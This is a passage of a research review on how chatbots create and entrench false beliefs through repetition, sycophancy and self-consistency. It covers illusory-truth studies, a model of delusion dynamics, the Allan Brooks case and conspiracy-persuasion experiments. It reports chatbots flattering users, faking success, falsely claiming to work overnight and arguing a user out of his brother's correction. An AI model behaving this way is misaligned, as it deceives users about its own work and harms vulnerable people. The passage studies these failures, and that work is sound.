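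An effect of 0.37 is modest. It would be about a quarter of a point on the scale used in Hassan and Barber (2021), *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, where people rated trivia from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). The effects in that study were larger. In its second experiment, 57 people saw statements up to 27 times and rated them a week later, together with new ones. New statements averaged 3.64, those seen once 4.26, those seen nine times 4.78 and those seen 27 times 4.87. The first exposure therefore produced half of the total increase, and the last 18 produced less than a tenth.

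Knowledge doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Hassan and Barber cite a 2015 experiment by Fazio and colleagues, in which repetition made statements such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard" seem truer even when they contradicted what participants knew. But people can rate a repeated claim as more true and still disbelieve it. *The Psychologist* describes an experiment in which people rated very implausible statements from −50 (definitely false) to +50 (definitely true). Repetition made claims such as "A monsoon is caused by an earthquake" seem less false on average, but their ratings stayed well below zero. Repetition moved 53% of participants towards belief and 28% away from it, and had no effect on the other 19%.

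### Why repeated statements seem true

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. A statement is easier to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often sensible, because true statements tend to be easier to process in everyday life, but it misleads people when the ease comes only from repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* adds that people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause.

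Good evidence supports this explanation. People also rate statements as truer when the font is easy to read, even without repetition. The effect can reverse when people learn in an experiment to associate ease with falsehood.

Fluency may not fully explain the effect. According to the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, which makes the statement more coherent as well as easier to process. Both accounts allow for an effect when a statement is reworded but keeps its meaning. Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between reworded and exact repetitions, although only 16 of their 366 effect sizes involved rewording. Rewording matters here because chatbots often make the same point in different words.

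Repetition had a smaller effect when people judged whether a statement was true on first reading it, averaging 0.10 compared with 0.47 when they simply read it. This protection seems to fade after about two days. Clear signs that a statement was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, tended to make repeated statements seem less true than new ones.

Repetition can also lower trust. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The interview stated up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. The repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, which lowered their trust. But *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility (2025)* reports that repetition can make a source seem more credible. A user who asks for reassurance may be less suspicious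 than a newspaper reader because the user prompted the repetition.

Most of this research compares how the same person rates repeated and new statements. Applying the origin criterion requires comparing people who heard a claim repeatedly with similar people who didn't, and only five of the 366 effect sizes came from such comparisons. Their average was 0.17, but the interval ran from −0.28 to 0.61, so they are very weak evidence either way.

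Repetition can also make it harder to tell where a belief came from. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes research in which people wrongly remembered having known repeated information before the experiment. A user who says "I already knew that" may therefore have learned it from the chatbot.

### From seeming true to being believed

If repetition only creates a feeling of familiarity, its effect might disappear once the person stops looking at the statement. *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (Mikell and Powell, 2022) tested this by checking whether people draw conclusions from statements they have merely seen. A feeling of familiarity should affect only the familiar statement, so drawing further conclusions from it would suggest that people believe it.

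The study used 24 pairs of statements about history. In one pair, the false premise was that no US astronauts had died since the Challenger explosion in 1986. This implies that the pair's true statement, that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003, is false. In other pairs, the false premise implied that another false statement was true.

In the second experiment, 286 people were told that some of the statements were false, then rated how interesting the premises were. Next, they judged the truth of the implied statements, which they had not seen before. Their truth ratings rose when the premise implied that a statement was true and fell when it implied that the statement was false. Familiarity can't easily explain the fall, because it should raise every rating. The effect was somewhat smaller for implied statements than for the premises themselves (0.38 compared with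 0.53 on the statistical model's scale).

Mikell and Powell acknowledge that participants may have guessed what the experiment was about, or thought they were meant to believe the premises. The result is still some evidence that exposure can produce belief in the sense used here, because accepting what follows from a statement is one of the usual signs of believing it.

A separate group in the first experiment was told that the same false premises were facts. This raised their ratings of the premises by 1.19 on the model's scale, more than twice the effect of mere exposure in the second experiment. A chatbot's answer is more like a statement presented as fact than like a quiz item, so much of a false answer's effect may occur before it is repeated.

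Chatbots can also add to a false belief. *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a hypothesis from psychiatrists in Britain and Germany that chatbots reinforce and elaborate false beliefs by mirroring the user's language, personalising their replies and avoiding contradiction. The psychiatrists call this the "amplification spiral". For example, if a user thinks a string of numbers is a message, a chatbot might supply a sender, a purpose and a next instruction. These details are new to the user but are not independent evidence that the numbers are a message. The hypothesis is plausible, but it is a proposed framework, not an experimental result.

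### No direct test with chatbot users

No published experiment seems to have varied how often a chatbot repeats a false claim to people and then measured their belief in it. The false-memory experiment by Chan and colleagues comes close, because its GPT-4 chatbot asked questions containing false details and then repeated those details in its comments. But the comments also endorsed the details, so the experiment can't separate the effects of repetition and endorsement.

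Other studies have tested language models. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) compared people with GPT-3, but had them rate statements instead of holding a conversation. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) showed four newer models five simulated news feeds in sequence, with one statement appearing in all five. Gemma-3-4b-it then rated the repeated statement as truer than unseen ones, but GPT-5-nano did not. Simulated users' answers could therefore depend on the model used, and simulated users are a poor substitute for people here.

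A direct test would compare people who read a false claim once with people who read it several times, with no new arguments or stronger endorsement. Until someone runs one, the statement-rating experiments give reason to expect that repetition has some effect, probably largest early on. They don't show how large the effect would be in a conversation that the user started and cares about.

### Nineteen people and 390,447 messages

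The most detailed evidence from real conversations is a statistical model in *The Dynamics of Delusion*. Mehta and colleagues analysed 390,447 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made it sentient, and many had developed pseudoscientific theories with mystical themes. A language model labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not. By these imperfect labels, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed one.

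The statistical model has four pathways of influence:

- Chatbot to user: a delusional message from the chatbot makes later ones from the user more likely. The researchers call this belief reinforcement.
- User to chatbot: the chatbot's later messages reflect the user's delusion, which they call belief mirroring.
- User to user: the user's own delusional messages make more of them likely. They call this belief entrenchment, a narrower use of the word than the one here.
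- Chatbot to chatbot: the chatbot's later messages stay consistent with its earlier ones. They call this self-consistency maintenance.

Each pathway has a running total, *z*, which starts at zero in each conversation. A delusional message from the source adds 1 to the total. The total then shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn of the person or chatbot receiving the influence:

*z* (now) = *e*^(−λ) × [*z* (previous turn) + new delusional messages]

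The decay rate, λ, determines how fast the influence fades. The coefficient, β, determines how strongly *z* affects the next message. For a user's message, the model adds the two relevant influences to a baseline, α:

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β × *z* (from the chatbot) + β × *z* (from the user)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The chatbot's messages have an equivalent formula. The half-life is the number of turns a message takes to lose half its influence. The first two columns of figures below come from Mehta and colleagues, and the last follows from their parameters.

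| Pathway | Coefficient (β) | Half-life in turns | Effect of one message on the odds at the next turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 |
| User to user | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 |

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots influenced the users by fitting a second model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. This model, which represents the view that chatbots echo a delusion without affecting it, fitted the data significantly worse (χ² = 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, *p* < 0.001). Knowing what the chatbot had written improved predictions of what the user would write, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

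The result is very unlikely to be chance, but with about 181,000 user messages, even a small improvement can be highly statistically significant. On average, the full model gave the label that occurred a probability less than 1% higher, in relative terms, than the reduced model.

### When the chatbot's influence overtakes the user's

A delusional message from the user has a strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but the effect fades quickly. A delusional message from the chatbot has a weaker effect on the user that fades more slowly. After *k* turns, the influence of one message is β*e*^(−λ*k*). The decay rates are 1.51 from user to chatbot and 0.86 from chatbot to user, so the two influences are equal when:

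5.68*e*^(−1.51*k*) = 1.25*e*^(−0.86*k*)

*k* = ln(5.68 ÷ 1.25) ÷ (1.51 − 0.86) ≈ 2.3

The chatbot's influence on the user is therefore larger from the third turn onwards.

| Turns after the message | User's influence on chatbot (log-odds) | Chatbot's influence on user (log-odds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The chatbot's influence on the user eventually overtakes the user's influence on the chatbot, but both are small by then. Over all later turns, one delusional message from the user has a total influence of 1.6 on the chatbot, while one from the chatbot has a total influence of 0.9 on the user, so the user's message still has more influence overall.

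Even so, the chatbots' average influence on users across these conversations (0.38) was higher than the users' average influence on chatbots (0.24), although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This is probably because the chatbots sent more than twice as many delusional messages as the users.

### How repeated messages add up

Influence accumulates when a new delusional message arrives before the effect of earlier ones has faded. For a user with average parameters and no recent delusional messages from either side, the model predicts a 5% chance that the next message endorses a delusion. One delusional message from the chatbot raises this to 8%, and a long unbroken run of them raises it to 11%. About half of that rise comes from the first message, and the first exposure likewise produced half of the increase in Hassan and Barber's second experiment. This similarity is only weak evidence that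 the same process causes both, because the predicted chance would level off in any model where influence fades this way.

The effect of the user's own messages accumulates more. If the user had endorsed the delusion in every recent message and the chatbot in none, the chance would be about 51%, rising to 72% if the chatbot had also endorsed it every time.

The chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the strongest pathway on average, at 1.09. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this influence multiplied the odds of endorsing a delusion by at least 7.4. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. They found that the chatbot's self-consistency did more to sustain delusions than sycophancy, which public discussion mostly blames. In their model, sycophancy covers the two pathways between user and chatbot.

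This offers another explanation for the three confirmations. The chatbot might have said yes the second and third times because it was agreeing with the user's leading questions, or because it was staying consistent with its first reply. An investigator could test this by asking the same leading question in a new conversation and in one that already contains a false "yes". If the false answer is much more common in the conversation with the earlier "yes", self-consistency is probably part of the cause, and making the chatbot less likely to agree with users might not be enough to fix the problem.

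### What the model leaves open

The model shows that delusional messages from a chatbot tend to come before delusional messages from the user, but this doesn't establish that they cause them. Suppose a user is becoming convinced that a chatbot is conscious, but has only asked hopeful questions so far. The labels may not count these as endorsing a delusion. The chatbot then claims to be conscious, and the user openly agrees. The chatbot's message would help predict the user's even if the user was about to say the same thing anyway. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that an experiment designed to produce long delusional episodes would be unethical.

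The sample is also unusual, because participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them and from contacts in the media. People who saw a false claim and ignored it had little reason to join. The results may describe severe cases well, but they can't show how often repeated false claims lead to such cases.

The coefficients also varied between people. Mehta and colleagues report that the chatbot's influence on users varied less than the users' influence on chatbots. But it varied slightly more relative to its average (50% compared with 42%), so the smaller absolute variation doesn't show that all 19 users were about equally easy to influence.

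The most important limitation for the question of repetition is that the labels record whether a message endorses any delusion, but not whether it repeats an earlier claim, offers supposed evidence or adds something new. The model therefore can't distinguish between these three things that may follow a first false reply. It also measures what people wrote, not how confident they were. A half-life of 0.81 turns describes how quickly a message's effect on later messages fades, but the user may go on believing its content for months.

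### A defining feature or a sign of severity?

There is a reasonable case for including repetition in the definition of an interaction-induced false belief. People can also pick up mistakes from a reference book, but it doesn't answer follow-up questions or adapt its errors to the reader. If the aim is to identify what is distinctive about conversation, how a belief builds up over many exchanges matters more than a single false statement.

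A definition that requires repetition would exclude people misled by a single false answer, such as someone who asks a chatbot once about a medicine and takes the wrong dose. In the imagined quarrels that Cheng and colleagues studied, one reply was enough to change how justified people felt. Requiring repetition would also make the classification depend on an arbitrary number of replies.

Repetition can strengthen ordinary errors too. The user who misread "I can't do that yet" might tell a partner that the report is on its way, and mention it again before bed. The belief may seem more certain each time, although the chatbot has done nothing to support it.

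Repetition is therefore better treated as a possible sign of severity, and only when the user also becomes more confident in the belief or more resistant to correction. Mehta and colleagues give some clinical support for this. They note that delusional beliefs are fairly common in the general population, and that clinically significant ones are distinguished more by the preoccupation, conviction and distress that come with them than by their presence. Entrenchment is only one kind of severity, however, because a single wrong dose of medication can do more harm than months of false praise.

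Repetition can also change which kind of error a user has made. If the user who misread the reply later writes "Great, thanks for working on it overnight" and the chatbot answers "You're welcome, it's coming along well", the chatbot has falsely confirmed a belief that began as the user's slip. Any confidence the user gains from that answer is interaction-induced.

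## Can the user still correct the belief?

A false belief usually does less harm if the user can find out that it is false. Correctability is the degree to which a user can notice, check and give up a false belief when good contrary evidence is available. It is part of epistemic agency, a person's control over forming, checking and revising their beliefs.

### Four steps to a correction

Suppose the user who received three false confirmations is still awake at eleven. Correcting the belief would usually take four steps:

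- Noticing a reason to doubt: the user opens the folder where the draft should be and finds it empty.
- Recalling where the claim came from: the user remembers that nobody except the chatbot said the work was under way.
- Reaching an independent source: the user reads the product's documentation, or phones a friend who knows how it works.
- Accepting the result: the user believes the friend, gets up and starts writing.

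A chatbot can interfere at each step. It can explain away the empty folder by saying it will upload everything at the end. Over a long conversation, its claims can become hard to tell apart from what the user already knew. Because it is always available, the user may ask it "Are you sure?" instead of asking the friend, and it can supply a rebuttal to whatever the friend says.

If each of the four steps succeeds for 80% of the users who reach it, only 41% complete all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The 80% is invented, and people can skip a step, for example by accepting a correction without remembering where the mistake came from. But the multiplication helps explain why a correction might work well in an experiment, where researchers handle the first three steps, and reach far fewer people outside it.

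Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) are most worried about the first step. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, they argue that fluent, coherent replies can make users more confident and readier to act without making their beliefs more reliable. Users keep returning to some possibilities and stop considering others, so gradually that they probably don't notice. The researchers suggest asking for the strongest counterargument, treating repeated rephrasing of a question as a cue to stop, and making at least one independent check before a high-stakes decision. These habits are sensible, but the paper only proposes a framework and doesn't test whether they work.

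One clear correction usually ends ignorance or miscommunication. A user with no view has no belief to give up, and a user can clear up a misreading by rereading the reply, or a misunderstood request by explaining it. But if the AI has confirmed a user's error three times, a user who scrolls up will find all three confirmations and may get a fourth by asking again.

Quick correction is typical of ordinary user errors but doesn't define them, because some are slow to correct. Someone who has already promised the report to a colleague may not want to hear that they misread a sentence, and some gaps in knowledge take years of study to fill.

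### Losing track of the source

A person who remembers a claim but not its source can't easily tell whether it needs checking. *When Hallucinations Travel* reports two preregistered studies of this problem. Participants read standardised information about medications, received an AI reply containing false claims, and chose a medication. The researchers varied the severity of the false claims.

In the first study, of 295 people, more severe hallucinations changed how participants understood a relationship involving risk and how they weighed onset and duration. They also made participants more likely to confuse where information came from. This confusion was greatest for an invented explanation of why something happens.

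The second study examined what 242 people said as they talked through their decisions. After more severe AI hallucinations, they used more of the false material, evaluated it less critically and relied less on the original information. They also reasoned less about sources when they recalled the exchange. Severity had more limited effects on what they later passed on and on their reflections afterwards.

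These participants had already received accurate information, but this was not enough to protect them. However, the studies compared more severe AI hallucinations with less severe ones, so the same false claims in a printed leaflet might have caused just as much confusion.

### Corrections that only partly work

Even people who remember and accept a correction may go on using the false claim. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who could recall the correction still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire, such as the explosions.

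One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in the story. Without the paint and gas, readers have no cause for the explosions, and they may prefer a discredited explanation to none. Another is that the false claim comes to mind more easily than its correction. Johnson and Seifert found that the false claim had less influence when readers received another cause, such as evidence of arson, which supports the first explanation. Such a gap may also be why the invented mechanism caused so much trouble in the medication study, since a mechanism connects the other claims in an account.

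In the overnight report example, telling the user "it isn't working on your draft" leaves them wondering why the chatbot said three times that it was. A better correction would add that chatbots can generate plausible but false statements about their own activity. It should also address any conclusions the user has drawn from the original belief. Someone who accepts that no draft is coming may still assume that the sales figures are ready.

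### Changing minds about conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had participants describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and *Can AI Chatbots Help To Reduce Support For Conspiracy Theories?* reports that the effect lasted at least two months. Many researchers had expected conspiracy beliefs to be especially hard to correct, because the people who hold them seemed to want to believe.

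Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* adds that a single reply was often enough to weaken the belief. ScienceUpFirst summarises a later experiment with nearly 1,000 people, in which the method worked whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a person, which suggests that the arguments matter more than who presents them.

The same abilities can also make beliefs less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Chatbots then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

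| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o with instructions to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among people assigned to that condition. In the first experiment, participants rated the chatbot that argued for the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger than those of the chatbot that argued against it, and they thought the two were about equally unbiased. So the conversation gave them little reason to suspect that the chatbot was misleading them.

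After the misleading chats, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had deceived them, and in a second chat it rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the misleading chat. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level. One participant's belief that the government controls behaviour with chemtrails rose from 49 to 99 after the first chat, then fell to 10 after the correction.

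This is good evidence that people can give up a false belief they have just acquired from a chatbot, but weaker evidence about whether they would in everyday life. The researchers gave participants a reason to doubt, identified the source of the false claims and supplied the rebuttal, so participants had only the last of the four steps to take. The beliefs were also only minutes old, and the researchers measured them again straight after the correction. The two-month result from 2024 concerns people whose belief a chatbot had lowered, so it doesn't show how long a belief raised by a chatbot would last, or whether it would gradually return after a correction.

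The false claims may also have kept some influence after the correction. People who heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting point in the first experiment and 12.9 in the second, while people who were misled and then corrected ended only 5.8 and 3.2 points below. But the correction focused more narrowly on rebutting particular claims, so it may just have made a weaker case against the theory.

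A belief based on selectively presented facts may be harder to correct than one based on false claims. GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points when instructed to be accurate, partly by presenting suggestive facts without their context. A friend who checked each sentence would find few errors and would have to supply the missing context.

### Allan Brooks

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, began discussing mathematics with ChatGPT after watching a video about pi with his son. He came to believe that he had invented a new kind of mathematics, "chronoarithmics", and that it could break the encryption that protects banks and governments. According to Fortune (2025), the conversation lasted 300 hours and ran to more than a million words. Brooks had plenty of doubts. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a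 New York Times investigation based on the transcript, reports that he asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT reassured him each time.

*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes several of these exchanges. When Brooks asked early on whether he sounded delusional, the chatbot replied, "Not even remotely crazy". A week into the conversation, he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it replied that the discovery was real. He later asked whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become. It answered, "Guilty as charged, Captain", which briefly comforted him. Brooks had noticed the flattery and the chatbot had more or less admitted it, but he still believed the discovery was real.

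He knew that the claims came from ChatGPT, so he had completed the first two steps. Most of his trouble was with finding an independent source:

- He sent screenshots to friends, but they were reading ChatGPT's account of the theory, and at least one of them came to believe it too.
- He asked for proof. When real programs made little headway, ChatGPT faked success, and he didn't know enough about computing to tell. At one point it also claimed that it could work while he slept, as in the overnight report.
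- He wrote to security experts and government agencies. Almost nobody answered, and ChatGPT explained the silence as a sign of how serious his findings were.
- He asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, but his prompts were leading. It replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein, which left open whether it was viable.

Brooks's older brother, an independent source, told him to snap out of it. Brooks reported this to ChatGPT, which wrote a long message explaining why he was not having delusions of grandeur. The fourth step failed here because Brooks trusted the chatbot over his brother.

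He began to change his mind when more people didn't reply. By late May, ChatGPT had convinced him that he had decoded a message from space, and he wrote to astronomers about it. He could understand why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but dozens of junior researchers had ignored him as well. Michigan Public (2026) similarly reports that he began to feel less certain when no one responded.

On 24 May he started a new chat with Gemini and asked the question neutrally, as a hypothetical. Gemini put the chance that such a discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and explained that the other chatbot was probably playing along with a story. He spent the next half hour relaying each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT conceded that none of it was real. (Whether such a concession is good evidence is a separate question.) Gemini's explanation may have helped because,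 unlike a bare "no", it showed how ChatGPT could have given three weeks of confident replies without there being a real discovery.

The journalists also gave parts of the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and asked them to continue it. Both confirmed the breakthrough, much as ChatGPT had. The journalists concluded that Gemini had helped Brooks because it had not been part of the ChatGPT conversation. Milton's account suggests the wording mattered too, since Brooks's earlier, leading questions to Gemini had failed. This fits research cited in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026), in which language models agreed more with health claims, including false ones, when the question presupposed them more strongly.

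Newer models may do better in long conversations. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers presented delusional beliefs to chatbots over up to 116 turns. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini gave the riskiest responses, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the safest.

It's unclear how far illness contributed to Brooks's resistance. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis. His therapist, who began seeing him in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Whatever the role of illness, whether someone can correct a false belief also depends on which corrections reach them. Brooks's belief had survived more than 50 reality checks, but it gave way within an hour or so of a neutral question to a different chatbot.

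### Checking a breakthrough

Eggsyntax's guide for people in Brooks's position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, begins with warning signs that might prompt the first step. These include a long discussion in which a chatbot confirms the breakthrough, no previous peer-reviewed work in the field, reassurance that the user isn't crazy, and experts who don't reply. The guide then recommends three rounds of checks.

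1. Give a written summary to a leading model that has not seen the project, preferably from a new account, with memory and personalisation off. The suggested prompt asks for a critical analysis, doesn't reveal that the work is the user's own, and mentions that some people have been fooled into thinking they are doing real research. The user should decide how much weight to give the answer before seeing it.
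2. Turn the idea into a specific, quantitative hypothesis that could prove false. Publicly record what it predicts, then run the experiment.
3. Write the shortest and clearest version possible, share the evidence, and politely ask other people for feedback.

The guide also warns users not to take a critical answer back to the original chatbot, which will probably persuade them to dismiss it. Brooks took Gemini's criticism back to ChatGPT and still corrected his belief, perhaps because he also took ChatGPT's rebuttals back to Gemini. Someone who stopped after the first rebuttal might have kept the false belief.

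Deciding in advance how much the answer should count is a good way to protect the fourth step. One commenter objected that engaging with the answer's arguments would be better. Eggsyntax replied that people who have been fooled usually have plenty of feedback on details, and that without some commitment they can easily dismiss an answer they don't like. Both are partly right, since a user can commit to taking a negative verdict seriously and still examine the reasons for it.

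Another commenter complained that the second round describes only one kind of science, since researchers also do useful work by making observations or explaining existing results. Eggsyntax largely agreed but worried that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse.

A third comment on eggsyntax's post suggests this worry is justified. The commenter recognised their own project in the warning signs and felt "crushed and humiliated". They then half-convinced themselves that the post did not apply, because the AI had only organised their reasoning, and carried on. They may have been right about their project, but their comment shows that someone can notice a reason to doubt, find good advice and still not act on it. In the simulations discussed earlier, by contrast, users who knew about sycophancy automatically took it into account.

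### Will the assistant object?

All these checks depend on the user having some doubt. An assistant could help users who have none by correcting the error unprompted. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested whether models do this, as one of six behaviours they think support human agency. Each of the 500 test messages is a paragraph of 100 to 200 words about an established topic, in which a simulated user makes one plausible factual error and doesn't ask for anything. OpenAI's o3 marked the responses, and rankings on this behaviour were very similar when other models did the marking.

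The average score for correcting misinformation was 39.6% across 25 models. The typical response didn't repeat the error but didn't mention it either, making it a missed correction as defined earlier.

| Model | Release | Correcting misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | August 2025 | 85.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | August 2025 | 79.2% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 73.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | May 2025 | 70.6% |
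| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 66.8% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 26.2% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 12.6% |

The overall average understates how well the newest models did. The five newest, released between late May and August 2025, averaged 75%, compared with 31% for the other 20. Sturgeon and colleagues note that xAI had the highest average of any developer and link this to its reputation for models that disagree with users. But they tested only two xAI models, and the averages for OpenAI and Anthropic include many older models. The best models from both companies scored higher than Grok 4.

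Sturgeon and colleagues also tested nine models from 2026 and report their average scores across all six behaviours. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 71.3%, while the other seven, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 30.9% and 44.2%. These averages are a poor guide to how well the models correct misinformation. GPT-5 (Thinking), for example, scored 85.3% on correcting misinformation but averaged 52.7% overall.

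A general instruction to support the user's autonomy raised the 2026 models' scores for correcting misinformation by only 2.8 points on average, compared with an instruction to follow requests directly. It raised their scores for leaving important decisions to the user by 30.1 points, but it mentioned important decisions and didn't mention misinformation.

The test is also easier than Brooks's situation in that each simulated user sends a single message, so the model has no earlier praise or false claims of its own to stay consistent with. A high score shows that a model can catch a factual error in a fresh conversation, but not that it would reverse itself after two weeks of agreement.

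### Was a better belief within reach?

If a user could easily have corrected a false belief, it seems fairer to blame them for keeping it. Peters (2026) examines this question for people who say that chatbots are conscious, in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* According to Peters, most experts think there is little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. That makes the belief poorly supported, but not necessarily false.

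Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that the sentence "ChatGPT is conscious" might express, ranging from marketing and make-believe to bizarre delusion. Sincere beliefs differ mainly in how people respond to evidence. A first-time user may infer consciousness from humanlike conversation and drop the idea after a good explanation. Peters counts this as an unbiased belief, even if it's false. Someone who explains away strong counterevidence has a biased belief. If the conviction becomes rigid and damages the person's life, it may be a delusion.

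Peters uses the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti's idea of "epistemic innocence" to decide when an irrational belief is excusable. The belief must bring a significant epistemic benefit, such as the curiosity or confidence a person needs to keep learning. Any less irrational belief that would bring the same benefit must also be unavailable to the person. It can be unavailable because the person is cognitively unable to reach it, because giving up the current belief would cause serious distress, or because it seems too alien to accept. Peters applies these conditions to four kinds of user.

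| User | Was a better belief within reach? | Peters's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows little about AI | Perhaps not, if fluent speech without consciousness makes no sense to them | Can be innocent |
| Lonely, grieving or ill | Perhaps only at a serious emotional cost | Can be innocent |
| Wants entertainment or convenience | Yes, though it would spoil the fun | Blameworthy |
| Technically trained | Yes, with good evidence to hand | Blameworthy |

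The second condition is the most useful. Peters accepts that a user may be blameless if a humanlike design has misled them and they have no access to better information, even if the belief did them no good. The emotional exception needs limits because giving up almost any cherished belief hurts. Peters mostly reserves it for people who depend on a chatbot for support because of illness, bereavement or isolation.

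Brooks falls somewhere between these types, because he could in principle have corrected his belief, but it would have been hard. He had access to Gemini through his job, and a neutral question might have given him the right answer weeks earlier. But he would have had to know that the wording mattered, and his first attempt had seemed to confirm the theory. He could also have listened to his brother, who was right but doesn't seem to have offered a detailed rebuttal of the mathematics.

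### Stubbornness without a chatbot

People also hold on to false beliefs they formed without a chatbot, even after being corrected. In a 1975 experiment by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback on how well they were doing. The researchers then revealed that they had fixed the feedback in advance. Participants who had received good scores still rated their ability higher than those who had received bad ones. Resistance to correction therefore doesn't by itself show that a belief came from AI.

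In the conspiracy experiments, too, resistance to correction was a misleading sign that a belief came from a chatbot. Participants in 2024 arrived with beliefs they had formed elsewhere, and on average kept about 80% of their original level of belief after talking to a chatbot that argued against those beliefs. In 2026, chatbots raised participants' belief within minutes, and a correction more than reversed the increase.

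A change in resistance is more informative. If someone used to accept their brother's advice about far-fetched ideas but stops during weeks of conversation with a chatbot, the conversation may be part of the reason, although illness, stress or an old quarrel could also explain the change. The person's arguments can also be informative. ChatGPT gave Brooks a ready-made explanation for his brother's doubts. When a user answers a friend's objection with an argument that first appeared in a chatbot's reply, the chatbot has probably contributed to the resistance.

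A chatbot that supplied a user's defence of a belief may still not have supplied the belief itself. Someone who has believed in chemtrails for 20 years can pick up a new defence from a chatbot in an afternoon.

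## What can chat transcripts show?

A transcript shows what the chatbot wrote, which is sometimes enough to tell whether it misled the user or the user made the error independently. If a user's false belief appears nowhere in the chatbot's replies, and no reply endorses it, the chatbot probably didn't cause it. A transcript can also show whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first. It's much harder to tell whether the user believed a false reply, or would have believed the same thing without it.

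### Rating 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for distorted beliefs in 1,499,397 conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations, and the researchers worked from the models' ratings and summaries.

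A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly technical work, simple factual questions or malicious requests. That left 110,233 conversations, or 7.4% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one on several scales, including a four-level scale for "reality distortion potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs about the world.

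| Level | What the chatbot does | Example from the rating instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Gives accurate information, corrects misunderstandings and admits uncertainty | Explains that headaches have many causes and recommends a doctor |
| Mild | Goes along with a questionable claim or leaves a minor error alone | Mentions "a lot of debate" about whether 5G towers caused Covid, without giving the scientific consensus |
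| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs repeatedly, or once when the stakes are high | Agrees that a neighbour could be spying through a smart TV and suggests unplugging it |
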